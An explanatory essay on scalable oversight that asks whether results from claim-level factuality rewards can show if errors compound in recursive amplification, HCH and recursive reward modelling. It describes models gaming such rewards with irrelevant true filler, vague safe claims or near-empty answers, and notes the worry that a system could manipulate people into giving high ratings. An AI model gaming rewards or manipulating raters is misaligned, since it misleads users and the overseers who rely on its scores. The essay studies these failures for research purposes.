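# Can one-level claim checking test whether errors compound in recursive amplification?

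## Recursive amplification and the claim that errors compound

Recursive amplification is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that no single person can check. A person, or a weaker model, splits a hard question into subquestions and gives them to helpers. The helpers split their questions again, and answers are passed back up until whoever has the original question can answer it. The idea dates from the mid-2010s and has several versions. Both critics and proponents have asked whether errors grow as they pass from level to level or whether the method can limit them.

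Developers have begun to train some language models with claim-level rewards, for which a program splits the model's answer into separate claims, checks each one and combines the verdicts into a score. Like recursive amplification, this training relies on splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. But a claim-level reward usually splits the answer only once, a flat decomposition in which no verdict depends on another. The worry about compounding errors concerns nested decomposition, where verdicts depend on other verdicts. It is therefore unclear how much the success of claim-level training can show about recursive amplification.

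### Work that no one can check

Training a model requires a way to score its output. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks where neither method works, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano et al. call these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the task nor take in enough of it to judge an attempt. Waiting for the outcome is possible but very slow. The usual alternative is to score a proxy such as user satisfaction, but they worried that this could fail too. User satisfaction may track long-term benefit well enough until a capable system starts to maximise it, and then the system may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

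Their worked example compares two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitates human judgement will copy judgement that may be far from the best available, and data on how the designs perform would take ten years to arrive. But a person with enough helpers could look into usefulness, cost and risk separately and then weigh them up.

### HCH

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised form of this arrangement. Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), asks the reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* to imagine a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on down. Applied to a cut-down version of the transit question, the tree looks like this:

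- Which of the two transit designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which serves the needs of particular riders better?
    - How many people would use each?
  - Which costs less?
    - What would each cost to build?
    - What would each cost to maintain?

The copy of Hugh assigned the building costs looks up comparable projects and answers without help. The copy above him receives two sets of figures, decides how to weigh money now against money later, and reports which design is cheaper. Hugh at the top sees two short answers and chooses a design. His choice is partly a value judgement, because the figures don't determine how much usefulness a given saving is worth.

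A leaf is a question that someone answers without splitting it, and a parent is a question whose answer depends on the answers below it. Tree depth is the number of splits between the top question and the leaves, so this tree has depth two. When a tree is used to judge a piece of work, the verifier is the person or model that decides whether a claim or step holds.

The recursion has to stop, because if every Hugh forwards his question, nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, suggested avoiding this by having Hugh answer whatever he can and split only what is too complicated. In the same discussion, paulfchristiano conceded that if the recursion never ends, the definition no longer specifies a single HCH, and a bad solution can satisfy it just as a good one can.

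Another commenter proposed ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask, and asked for the hardest problem such a tree could solve. Christiano guessed that it could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with a richer way of passing messages, but said most people are less optimistic. A full tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thinking. Some of those days will produce wrong answers however careful Hugh is, so how well the tree works depends heavily on how a wrong answer affects the answers above it.

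### From the tree to a trained model

Since nobody can hire a billion copies of Hugh, iterated amplification trains a model to answer roughly as the tree would. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help, and X answers it. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then H uses X's answers to answer the original question. Training then adjusts X to predict H's final answer from the question alone, and the cycle starts again with the improved X.

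At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help, so X can learn only how H answers the questions that H can manage alone. Once X can answer those, H can break slightly harder questions into subquestions that X can answer, and X learns to answer the harder questions directly. To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers.

Each round splits a question only once. Depth comes from repeating the rounds, because the X that answers the current round's subquestions learned from the splits of earlier rounds. Nobody writes out the whole tree, and the finished model need not reason in the tree's steps. So a mistake that X picks up in one round can come back later as a subanswer to any question that touches the same subject.

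*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the limit that the imitation version of this training approaches, given infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. A real model falls short of that limit, so imperfect learning adds errors to any mistakes Hugh makes himself.

### Judging work in pieces

In factored evaluation, judges use the same kind of tree to evaluate an existing answer. Each judge assesses one small step and sees only the material for that step. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. One expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted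 against the argument.

Other people then judged one step each without seeing the remaining steps. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another might see the main claim and its subclaims and be told to assume that all the subclaims were true. The argument passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid. Ought counts the quotations as a level and so gives this tree a depth of two, but its depth is one by the definition above because the main claim splits only once. No judge in factored evaluation reads the entire argument, whereas in debate, a rival proposal in which AI systems argue before a judge, the judge usually reads the entire exchange.

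*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the recursion to training rewards. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to earn a high predicted score. In recursive reward modelling, a first agent learns tasks that the user can judge unaided, then helps the user judge a second agent, which helps with a third. If the newest agent writes fantasy novels, the user can score a novel without reading all of it, because assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of iterated amplification that uses learned rewards instead of imitation.

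Leaving a consideration out of a tree does more harm when the tree's score is used as a reward. The transit tree above leaves out risk, which Christiano and colleagues include in theirs. If the tree is only used to answer questions, the omission leaves the answer incomplete. If an agent trains on the resulting score, nothing discourages it from proposing dangerous designs. Leike and colleagues therefore require the split to be exhaustive, since a new agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent could propose the split and another could look for omissions, though this moves some of the burden onto the second agent.

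Their argument for safety resembles a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for every whole number by proving it for 1 and then proving that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The user can judge the first agent directly. If that agent is aligned, meaning that it acts as the user intends, then the user can soundly judge the second agent with its help, so the second agent is aligned too, and so on up the hierarchy.

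In practice, training passes on alignment only approximately. If each agent is slightly further from the user's intentions than its predecessor, every step can look acceptable while the alignment claim about the last agent in a long chain guarantees very little. Leike and colleagues call it "an important open question" whether a narrower agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next one, or whether the process can correct itself so that small mistakes fade. On their account, the induction holds only if someone can bound how much error accumulates and if reward modelling produces aligned agents in the first place.

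### What "compounding" might mean

People who argue about whether errors compound tend to mean one of three different claims, and evidence on one may be of little relevance to the others.

The simplest claim is that naive composition makes failure more likely at each level. "Naive" here means that a parent accepts every answer from the level below and needs all of them to be right. Suppose a parent relies on ten answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The parent then fails almost 10% of the time, and a grandparent that relies on ten such parents fails more often than it succeeds. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says in general terms that the combination gains capability but loses reliability. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this loss in algorithmic puzzles, where the amplified system was slightly less accurate at one recursion depth than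 the model alone was at the depth below.

The ten-answer arithmetic is a worst case, though. Hugh can still pick the cheaper transit design if the building costs are off by a tenth and the two designs differ by half. How often a wrong answer at one level causes a wrong answer at the level above probably varies a good deal from task to task, and it has to be measured.

The hopeful claim is that redundancy and checking can offset the loss. Hugh might put the same subquestion to three copies and take the majority answer, or ask another copy to look for flaws. Leike and colleagues mention groups of agents, and agents that learn to look for and counteract mistakes. CeSIA gives the example of three instances of one language model analysing the same patient's symptoms. A vote removes errors that the instances make separately, but instances of one model may well make the same error, which a vote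 would not remove.

Reliability can also be confused with average performance. Christiano and colleagues point out that any improvement from collaboration between copies of X is enough: if ten copies together do 10% better than one, the result is still a useful training signal. That seems right about the average, but a system could improve on average in every round while its rare, serious failures became more frequent. The hopeful claim is also consistent with the simple one. Whether errors grow or shrink with depth depends on whether each level adds more errors than the checking removes, so the dispute is about which of these quantities is larger in practice.

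The remaining claim is that a judge who sees only a fragment may lack the context needed to judge it, and that this loss may grow with depth. One of Ought's claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as kids and brats, which made the claim look plausible. The reviewer was talking about immature adults. Other passages made this fairly clear (one of the activists is a college graduate, for example), but these hints were scattered through the review and hard to condense into a short rebuttal quotation. A judge who accepted the claim made no reasoning error, and more judges would not have helped much, since all of them would have read the same quotations.

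Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a broader doubt in an exchange on its website. He did not see how many not-so-bright agents could add up to a powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running the code of a smarter AI that none of them understood. Christiano's reply was about safety. He proposed starting with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combining them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and repeating the process. Even if one accepts this, it remains unclear where the understanding would come from.

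It is unclear whether deeper trees would increase or reduce the loss. With each further split, a judge sees less of the original text, and a parent has to rely on verdicts where it might have read the text itself, so the loss could well get worse. Ought expected larger trees to help, because they leave room for subclaims that state what a short quotation leaves out. For example, a review can praise a film across a whole paragraph without any one sentence doing so, and a small tree handles such cases badly. Ought hoped that a tree of depth five (four splits, as counted here) would reliably settle a larger set of claims than its own tree did.

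## How a claim-level reward is computed and what it has achieved

Ought had people judge every step of its argument trees. That would be far too slow for training, which requires scoring several answers to each of thousands of prompts. A claim-level reward splits each answer only once, into claims, and uses language models and a search engine instead of human judges.

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Helen Marsh, an invented bridge engineer, and the model's answer makes ten claims. Nine are true, and one, that Marsh won a national engineering medal, is false. Two of the true claims are that she was chief engineer of the Calder Bridge and that the bridge collapsed in 1974. A reader will probably conclude from these two that her design failed, because the biography doesn't mention that the bridge collapsed after a ship struck it.

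### From an answer to a score

Once the model has written the biography, a second model, the extractor, lists its claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the extractor replaces "she" with "Marsh" and breaks up compound sentences. VeriScore, the 2024 scoring program used in most of the experiments below, keeps only claims that evidence could support or refute, so it would drop a remark about the bridge's beauty. Any mistake in splitting the text into claims carries over into the score.

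The program then looks for evidence on each claim, usually through a web search, and the verifier labels the claim as supported or unsupported. Some versions also separate refuted claims from unresolved ones. In VeriScore, a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing, so the labels depend heavily on where the program looks. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points for every model that answered at length.

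To check the verifier, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims by hand, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Its leaf error, the rate of wrong verdicts on the parts checked directly, was therefore about 16% on this sample, although the two annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

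The simplest way to combine the labels is to take the share of supported claims, or factual precision:

precision = F / T

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. If the verifier makes no mistakes, Marsh's biography scores 9/10, or 0.9. Even then, the score doesn't reflect the most misleading thing about the biography, because the parent verdict is only an average of the ten claim verdicts and no step after the split considers the two bridge claims together.

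Finally, reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model. Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four biographies of Marsh receive rewards of 0.92, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.66, the average is 0.78 and the first biography has an advantage of 0.14. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

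Although the claims are checked one by one, this advantage is a single number that applies to the whole answer. If the biography with the false medal scores higher than the rest of its group, training reinforces the medal sentence along with everything else. The model learns only over many samples that such claims tend to lower the score.

### Gaming the score

Factual precision is easy to game, in the sense that a model can raise it without giving a better answer. A biography that states only that Marsh was an engineer scores 1/1 and beats the fuller one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, therefore use a reward with more parts:

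reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail at a diminishing rate. J measures relevance and general quality. It is 1 if a language-model judge rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights of the detail term and J, and an answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. In the main experiment λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so the detail term is switched off. If the judge rates Marsh's biography above the original model's, the reward is 9/11 + 0.1, or about 0.92.

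Even with λ at 0, the reward discourages very short answers. Amatya and colleagues point out that when two answers have the same precision, the extra 1 in the denominator gives the one with more claims a higher reward. The one-claim biography now earns 1/2 on the first term, compared with 9/10 for a biography with the nine true claims and no medal.

A model can also game the score by making safer claims. "Marsh worked on bridges" and "Marsh was chief engineer of the Calder Bridge" each count as one supported claim, but the first is much less likely to be wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that a model they trained on the VeriScore reward tended to write superficial, high-level descriptions. The detail term can't prevent this because it counts claims regardless of how informative they are.

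The model can also add true material that nobody asked for. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long series of correct facts about it. The answer scored well on precision and detail, and only the relevance term discourages answers like this.

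With μ at 0.1, that reason is weak. Suppose the model adds twenty true sentences about suspension bridges in general to Marsh's biography. The first term rises from 9/11 to 29/31, a gain of about 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 the model can lose if the judge rules against the padded answer. Amatya and colleagues found the same imbalance in practice. The reward rose with the amount of filler, their term for true but irrelevant claims, in a biography because the precision term outweighed the relevance term.

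By the same arithmetic, the reward does little to discourage the misleading inference. Adding a sentence saying that a ship struck the bridge would remove the false impression, but it would raise the first term from 9/11 to 10/12, as much as any other true sentence would. Deleting the claim about the collapse would also remove the false impression, but it would lower the first term to 8/10. The quality judge might detect the problem, but it compares two answers in general and has no evidence about the bridge.

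*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) handles the number of claims differently, by adding 1 for each correct claim and subtracting a fixed amount ε for every claim, right or wrong. The biography would earn 9 − 10ε. Stating a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being right is greater than ε, which is a sensible rule for doubtful claims like the medal. But a claim that is certainly true but irrelevant still earns 1 − ε, unless the reward's other conditions exclude it.

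Some kinds of gaming depend on the task. When a model answers from documents supplied with the question, it can raise a statement-by-statement score by copying sentences from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defences against this only shift the gaming elsewhere.

### Meta's results and an attempt to reproduce them

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on its own most factual answers to about 3,000 synthetic questions, and then ran GRPO on another 4,000. They made VeriScore fast enough to use during training by running its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. They tested the model on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers.

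The table gives averages over the six sets for different versions of the reward. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
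| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All terms, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All terms, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version that rewards detail without the relevance term has the best factual scores but the worst win rate. Its precision and number of supported claims both rose, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated them. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate above 50%.

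They also compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair more factual than the other. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. They attribute GRPO's advantage to both the richer reward and the use of fresh answers during training. The reward probably accounts for most of the gap in win rate, because GRPO trained on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%.

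All of these scores are automatic, and no person checked the answers. The same method, VeriScore, produced both the training reward and the test result, though it used different models for each.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results and got much weaker ones. They used the same starting model but a tenth of the published training, and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the full model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They then compared five factuality methods on common tests. For the Meta reward, they found one significant gain over the untrained model. After they filtered out irrelevant claims, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and coverage rose by 0.017. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, dropped from 41.6% to 23.1%.

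This training run was too short to show that the published gains are false, and Amatya and colleagues don't claim that it does. Removing irrelevant claims lowered biography precision by about four points for the model trained with the Meta reward and about seven for the untrained model. On general questions, it lowered precision by about fifteen points for the trained model and thirteen for the untrained one. Adding filler clearly raises the reward, but in this run the model didn't consistently learn to produce more of it.

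### Rewarding coverage with a checklist

Counting supported claims only crudely measures whether an answer covers what it should. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) replaces the count with a checklist for each question. Before training, its method, KLCF, samples eight answers from the original model, extracts their claims, checks them against Wikipedia and keeps the important ones that have support. The checklist therefore contains facts that the model can already produce but may leave out of any one answer.

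During training, another model marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the share of all items marked consistent, and checklist precision is the same share with missing items excluded. Neither measure covers claims outside the checklist. A small model trained on the Wikipedia verdicts therefore estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the reward includes the average of these estimates. In the preferred setting, this average has a weight of one half, and recall and checklist precision have one quarter each. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length. Training uses no web search, and the factual part of the reward takes about two seconds per answer when computed in parallel, compared with about eleven for VeriScore.

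If one of the eight sampled answers about Marsh mentioned the ship and Wikipedia confirmed it, the ship is on the checklist, and a biography that leaves it out loses recall. If none of the samples mentioned it, the method gives no special reason to include it.

Li and colleagues tested KLCF on Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Training the 14-billion-parameter base model with KLCF raised its score on FActScore, a test of factual precision in biographies, from 46.8% to 61.2%. GRPO with FActScore as the reward reached 54.8%. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for answers several paragraphs long, KLCF raised recall from 0.614 to 0.776 and precision from 0.685 to 0.704. The 7-billion and 32-billion models also improved. KLCF's advantage over the FActScore reward was less clear when training started from a version that had already learned from another model's reasoning. In that case, the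 FActScore reward did better on FActScore, at 57.6% against 55.7%, but worse on recall.

Changing the weights revealed a trade-off between the two aims. With the truthfulness term alone, FActScore rose to 69.6%, but recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.661 to 0.369, and the judge preferred the trained model's LongFact answers only 36.8% of the time. With the checklist alone, recall on the Wikipedia questions rose slightly and precision fell slightly below the untrained model's. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off. Its rewards use a list of key points that a useful answer should cover, some required and some optional. Strict rewards for supported claims reduced coverage, while rewards for coverage alone led to more unsupported claims.

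### Averaging the claims or checking the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues doubt that the answer needs to be split into claims. In their binary reward, a verifier checks the entire answer against retrieved documents for contradictions. The answer scores 1 if the verifier finds none and 0 otherwise. An answer with one false claim scores no higher than an answer with ten, so padding it with true statements doesn't help. Marsh's biography scores 0 if a document contradicts the claim about the medal, but it scores 1 if the documents don't mention medals.

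This verifier receives both bridge sentences together, plus any document that mentions the ship. It could in principle detect the false impression that claim-by-claim checking misses. It is uncertain whether it would, because the biography gives no cause for the bridge's collapse and so contradicts nothing.

On Qwen3-8B, the average share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with the VeriScore reward. The gap was wider on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the share was 37.7% with the binary reward and 46.9% with VeriScore. The two rewards also had different side effects on Qwen3-8B. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, the score was 54.7 before training, 53.9 with the binary reward and 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. In biographies, the model trained with the binary reward mostly dropped incorrect claims.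 Its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones stayed nearly constant, at 8.6 compared with 8.8 before training.

The binary reward has its own weakness, because an answer with almost no content contradicts nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model wrote very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too small.

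Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran both rewards in *Only Say What You Know* as baselines for their own method, calibration-aware generation. Their F1 score combines precision with the number of supported claims, capped at an expected total. The figures are averages over five test sets.

| Model | Before training | Claim-averaging reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
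| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points here, and neither has much effect on the smaller Qwen models. The choice of measure explains part of the contrast with the earlier study, but probably not all of it, since an answer that loses true claims along with false ones can gain precision without gaining F1. If twenty supported claims count as a full biography, the claim counts that Chen, Asai and colleagues report would raise F1 from roughly 0.35 to 0.51, whereas the binary reward left Qwen3-8B's biography score almost unchanged in the rerun. The two teams' training runs must have had quite different effects.

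Calibration-aware generation uses claim verdicts to label training data, not as a reinforcement learning reward. Luo and colleagues divide the model's reasoning into steps and each step into claims. VeriScore checks the claims, and a step counts as reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. The two smaller Qwen models also learn from a larger one. The better scores in the last column therefore show that claim verdicts make useful training labels, but they aren't evidence for either reward.

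None of these studies was designed to vary tree depth. The comparison between the averaging and binary rewards does compare one split with no split, but the evidence and the test also differed. In the study by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the claim verifier received four short passages for each claim and checked whether they supported it, while the whole-answer verifier received eight longer passages for the entire answer and checked only for contradictions. Calibration-aware generation splits reasoning twice when labeling it, first into steps and then into claims, but a fixed threshold turns the claim verdicts into a step label, and Luo and colleagues didn't compare this arrangement with a shallower or deeper one. All the results here concern the quality of finished answers, and none of the studies measured how an error in one verdict affects a verdict above it.

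### Developers' own use in training

Many developers and researchers use claim-level scores only to test models. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore on two DeepSeek models and found support for 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and 55.0% of those made by the non-reasoning model, V3. Such a test doesn't show how DeepSeek trained either model. The Meta and Baidu papers describe training on claim-level scores, but only in research experiments on existing open models.

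*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Baichuan on its medical model, describes a clearer case of a developer using claim checking to train its own released model. Baichuan had trained the previous version mainly with rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge marks one by one. Once the model met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details for small gains, which made false statements more likely. For M3, Baichuan added a fact verifier that runs alongside the rubrics and supplies part of the reward.

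The extractor is an 8-billion-parameter model that learned the task from GPT-5, because GPT-5 was too slow to use during training. The verifier searches clinical guidelines and similar sources, decides when it has enough evidence, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. One round of training can produce thousands of claims, so Baichuan stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same wording or nearly the same meaning. The share of claims with a stored verdict grew from below 40% to about 80%, which removed roughly 85% of the searches.

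Reusing verdicts can also introduce errors. If the program treats two claims that differ only in the dose of a drug as equivalent, it may give the second a verdict that is correct only for the first. Baichuan acknowledges this and describes a separate step to reduce such errors. The company reports that its model made fewer false statements than competing models in tests without search tools, but claim checking was only one of several parts of the training that produced those results.

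## What one level can reveal about error over many levels

A claim-level reward and one round of iterated amplification both split something once and combine the results, but they differ in almost every part, and several of the differences affect how far an error can spread. The results of claim-level training are therefore not direct evidence about each round of amplification, and researchers have to find out more than what happens when the rounds repeat.

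### A claim check and one step of amplification

The table compares a check on Helen Marsh's biography with one step of amplification on the transit question, where H is the person and X is the model that helps.

| | Claim check on the biography | One step of amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Material to split | A finished answer | An open question |
| Who splits it | An extractor that reads the whole answer | H, who thinks of subquestions |
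| What the leaves rest on | Search results and other documents | Answers from X |
| Who combines the parts | A formula such as F / T | H, using judgement |
| What passes upward | A score | An answer, which X then learns to give unaided |

An extractor can overlook a claim, but it works from an existing text, while H starts with only a question and has to think of everything that matters. In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues describe, H also asks the subquestions in sequence, so a wrong answer about passenger numbers could lead H to ask the wrong questions about cost. In a claim check, a wrong verdict on Marsh's medal doesn't affect how the program handles her other claims.

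The claim verifier compares each claim with documents that usually exist independently of the model. X's answers, by contrast, come from a model that learned from H's earlier answers, and there is no outside measure of a good answer to correct them. This difference is smaller at the bottom of a deep tree. Given a question about a hundred-page design document, H could keep splitting it until each subquestion depends only on an isolated fact in the document. A claim check therefore resembles the lowest level fairly closely and the higher levels much less.

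At those higher levels, H has to weigh facts and values, and can get this wrong even when every subanswer is right. Computing F / T involves no such judgement, and the next level can't use the result. Someone investigating bridge failures may want to know whether Marsh's design was at fault, and learning that nine tenths of the claims in her biography have support doesn't help them.

Factored evaluation falls between one-level claim checking and recursive amplification. Like a claim check, it starts from a finished answer, but judges combine the verdicts and can pass their own verdict up to another judge.

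### The case for testing a single level

The best argument for flat tests is that each round of iterated amplification splits a question only once. Errors can therefore compound only if single steps pass them on, and researchers can test a single step. If they showed that a step's answers never have a higher error rate than the subanswers it uses, the error rate wouldn't rise over any number of rounds. Leike and colleagues need this kind of inductive step for their safety argument, and testing it wouldn't require a tree with a billion questions.

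For the induction to work, each step's output has to be usable as input to the next. A claim check takes in claims and documents and returns a score, which another claim check can't use. A developer could instead treat every biography that scores above 0.9 as reliable and use it as a source for further answers. Accepted biographies would then have an error rate, the share that are wrong in a way that matters, and it would carry over to the next level. None of the claim-level training studies described above measured this rate.

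The step also has to work on the questions that come up in later rounds. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must cover all the subquestions that H asks. Their experiments began with a set that already did, but for a realistic task someone would have to construct one. A low error rate on biographies is weak evidence about the error rate on questions that H might ask in the tenth round. The second model, which imitates H, also needs continual retraining, because it learns how H responds to subanswers from X, and X keeps changing.

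A round also includes training. X may not reason in the same steps as H, so it may make different mistakes. Training could remove some of H's errors or add others.

A well-designed one-level test could meet these demands. It would have to cover a full round and show, with more than one measurement, how the error rate of the answers depends on the error rate of the subanswers.

### When every part has to be right

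Let e be the error rate of the answers below a parent and b the number of answers it relies on. The composition error, c, is the rate at which a parent verdict is wrong although all the verdicts below it are right. If the parent needs every part to be right and errors are independent, its own error rate e′ is:

e′ = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)^b

Here (1 − e)^b is the chance that all b parts are right, and 1 − c is the chance that the parent then combines them correctly. With ten parts, a leaf error of 2% and no composition error, the parent is wrong 18% of the time. A grandparent built from ten such parents is wrong 87% of the time, because it depends on a hundred leaves. With one more level there are a thousand leaves, and the chance that all of them are right is about two in a billion.

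In the theoretical preprint *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the same rule and shows that the chance of a right answer falls towards zero as depth increases unless the leaves and the combining are both perfect. In one example, each question has three parts, the leaves are right 55% of the time, and combining fails 10% of the time. The top answer is right 15% of the time after one level and 0.3% of the time after two.

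An average of claim verdicts doesn't behave like this. Suppose every claim in a set of biographies is true and the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of them. A biography with ten claims then scores 0.98 on average, where a perfect verifier would give it 1. If another level averages ten of these scores, the result is again 0.98 on average. Adding levels leaves the average shortfall at 0.02, while the standard deviation falls from about 0.044 with ten claims to 0.014 with a hundred.

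The chance that a score is exactly right falls just as quickly as under the rule that needs every part to be right, to 82% with ten claims and 13% with a hundred. But a score of 0.98 instead of 1 hardly matters for training, while one false step in a hundred invalidates a proof. Whether errors compound therefore depends partly on whether the parent's answer has to be exactly right or only close.

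In the claim-level experiments, some models improved when they trained on VeriScore's average, even though VeriScore disagreed with the annotators' consensus on about 16% of claims. An average can tolerate such errors, but a parent that needed ten verdicts to all be right would fail more than 80% of the time at that error rate. So these improvements aren't evidence that a tree could tolerate the same leaf error if its parents needed every part to be right.

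Averaging only postpones this problem if somebody eventually has to act on the score. If a program accepts every biography that scores at least 0.9, a small error in the score changes the decision only for biographies close to 0.9. The decision's error rate therefore depends on how many biographies score near 0.9 as well as on how good the verifier is.

### Two rules that give the same result at one level

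Most parents probably need some of their parts to be right, but not all. A simple rule that covers many such cases is:

e′ = c + s · e

The new quantity s, the transmission, is how much the parent's error rate rises for each percentage point of error in the verdicts below it. For example, two trees both have a leaf error of 5%, but one follows rule A and the other follows rule B. Under rule A, parents add no mistakes of their own but double the error they receive, so c is 0 and s is 2. Under rule B, parents make mistakes 8% of the time even with perfect inputs but pass on only two fifths of the error below them, so c is 8% and s is 0.4.

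| | Leaves | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Rule B | 5% | 10% | 12% | 12.8% | 13.1% |

After one level, the error rate in both trees has risen from 5% to 10%. If a flat experiment gave this result, we couldn't tell which rule had produced it. After four levels, one tree is wrong 80% of the time and the other about 13%.

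Under rule B, the error rate cannot exceed 13.3%. It stops growing at c / (1 − s), or 0.08 / 0.6, where a level's output has the same error rate as its input. There is a ceiling like this whenever s is below 1. If s is 1, each level adds c, and if s is above 1, each level adds more error than the last until the rate reaches its maximum.

Rule A can't hold exactly, since a fifth level would give an error rate of 160%. It overstates the growth at high error rates because it double-counts cases where both parts are wrong. For a parent that needs two independent parts, the exact formula gives error rates of 9.8%, 18.5%, 33.7% and 56% for the four levels. This growth is close to rule A's at first and slower later, but there is still no useful ceiling.

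Transmission, s, is roughly the number of answers a parent relies on multiplied by the chance that a single wrong one changes its verdict. With ten answers and a 4% chance, s is about 0.4. For the error to level off in a tree with ten parts per question, a wrong answer has to change the verdict above it less than one time in ten. That seems achievable when the parts are rough estimates. For example, Hugh's choice between the transit designs didn't change when the building costs were off by 10%. It seems much harder when the parts are steps in an argument. Asking more subquestions also raises s, unless each wrong answer then becomes less likely to change the verdict.

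The two rules call for different remedies. Halving the leaf error to 2.5% halves rule A's four-level error to 40%, but leaves rule B's at 13.1%. Where rule B holds, a better claim verifier barely reduces the error of a deep tree, and developers should work on how parents combine what they receive. A developer who knew only the one-level result wouldn't know whether to improve the verifier or the way parents combine claims.

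Testing the same level again at a different leaf error would distinguish rule A from rule B. At a leaf error of 10%, rule A gives 20% and rule B gives 12%. Researchers could change the leaf error by planting wrong verdicts in the leaves.

Even good estimates of c and s at one level might not apply at the next. Near the leaves, parents combine facts from documents, while near the top they weigh considerations with no common unit. If the top parent in rule B's tree had a composition error of 20% and the levels below stayed at 8%, the final error would be about 25%. A flat claim check gives no information about that top parent.

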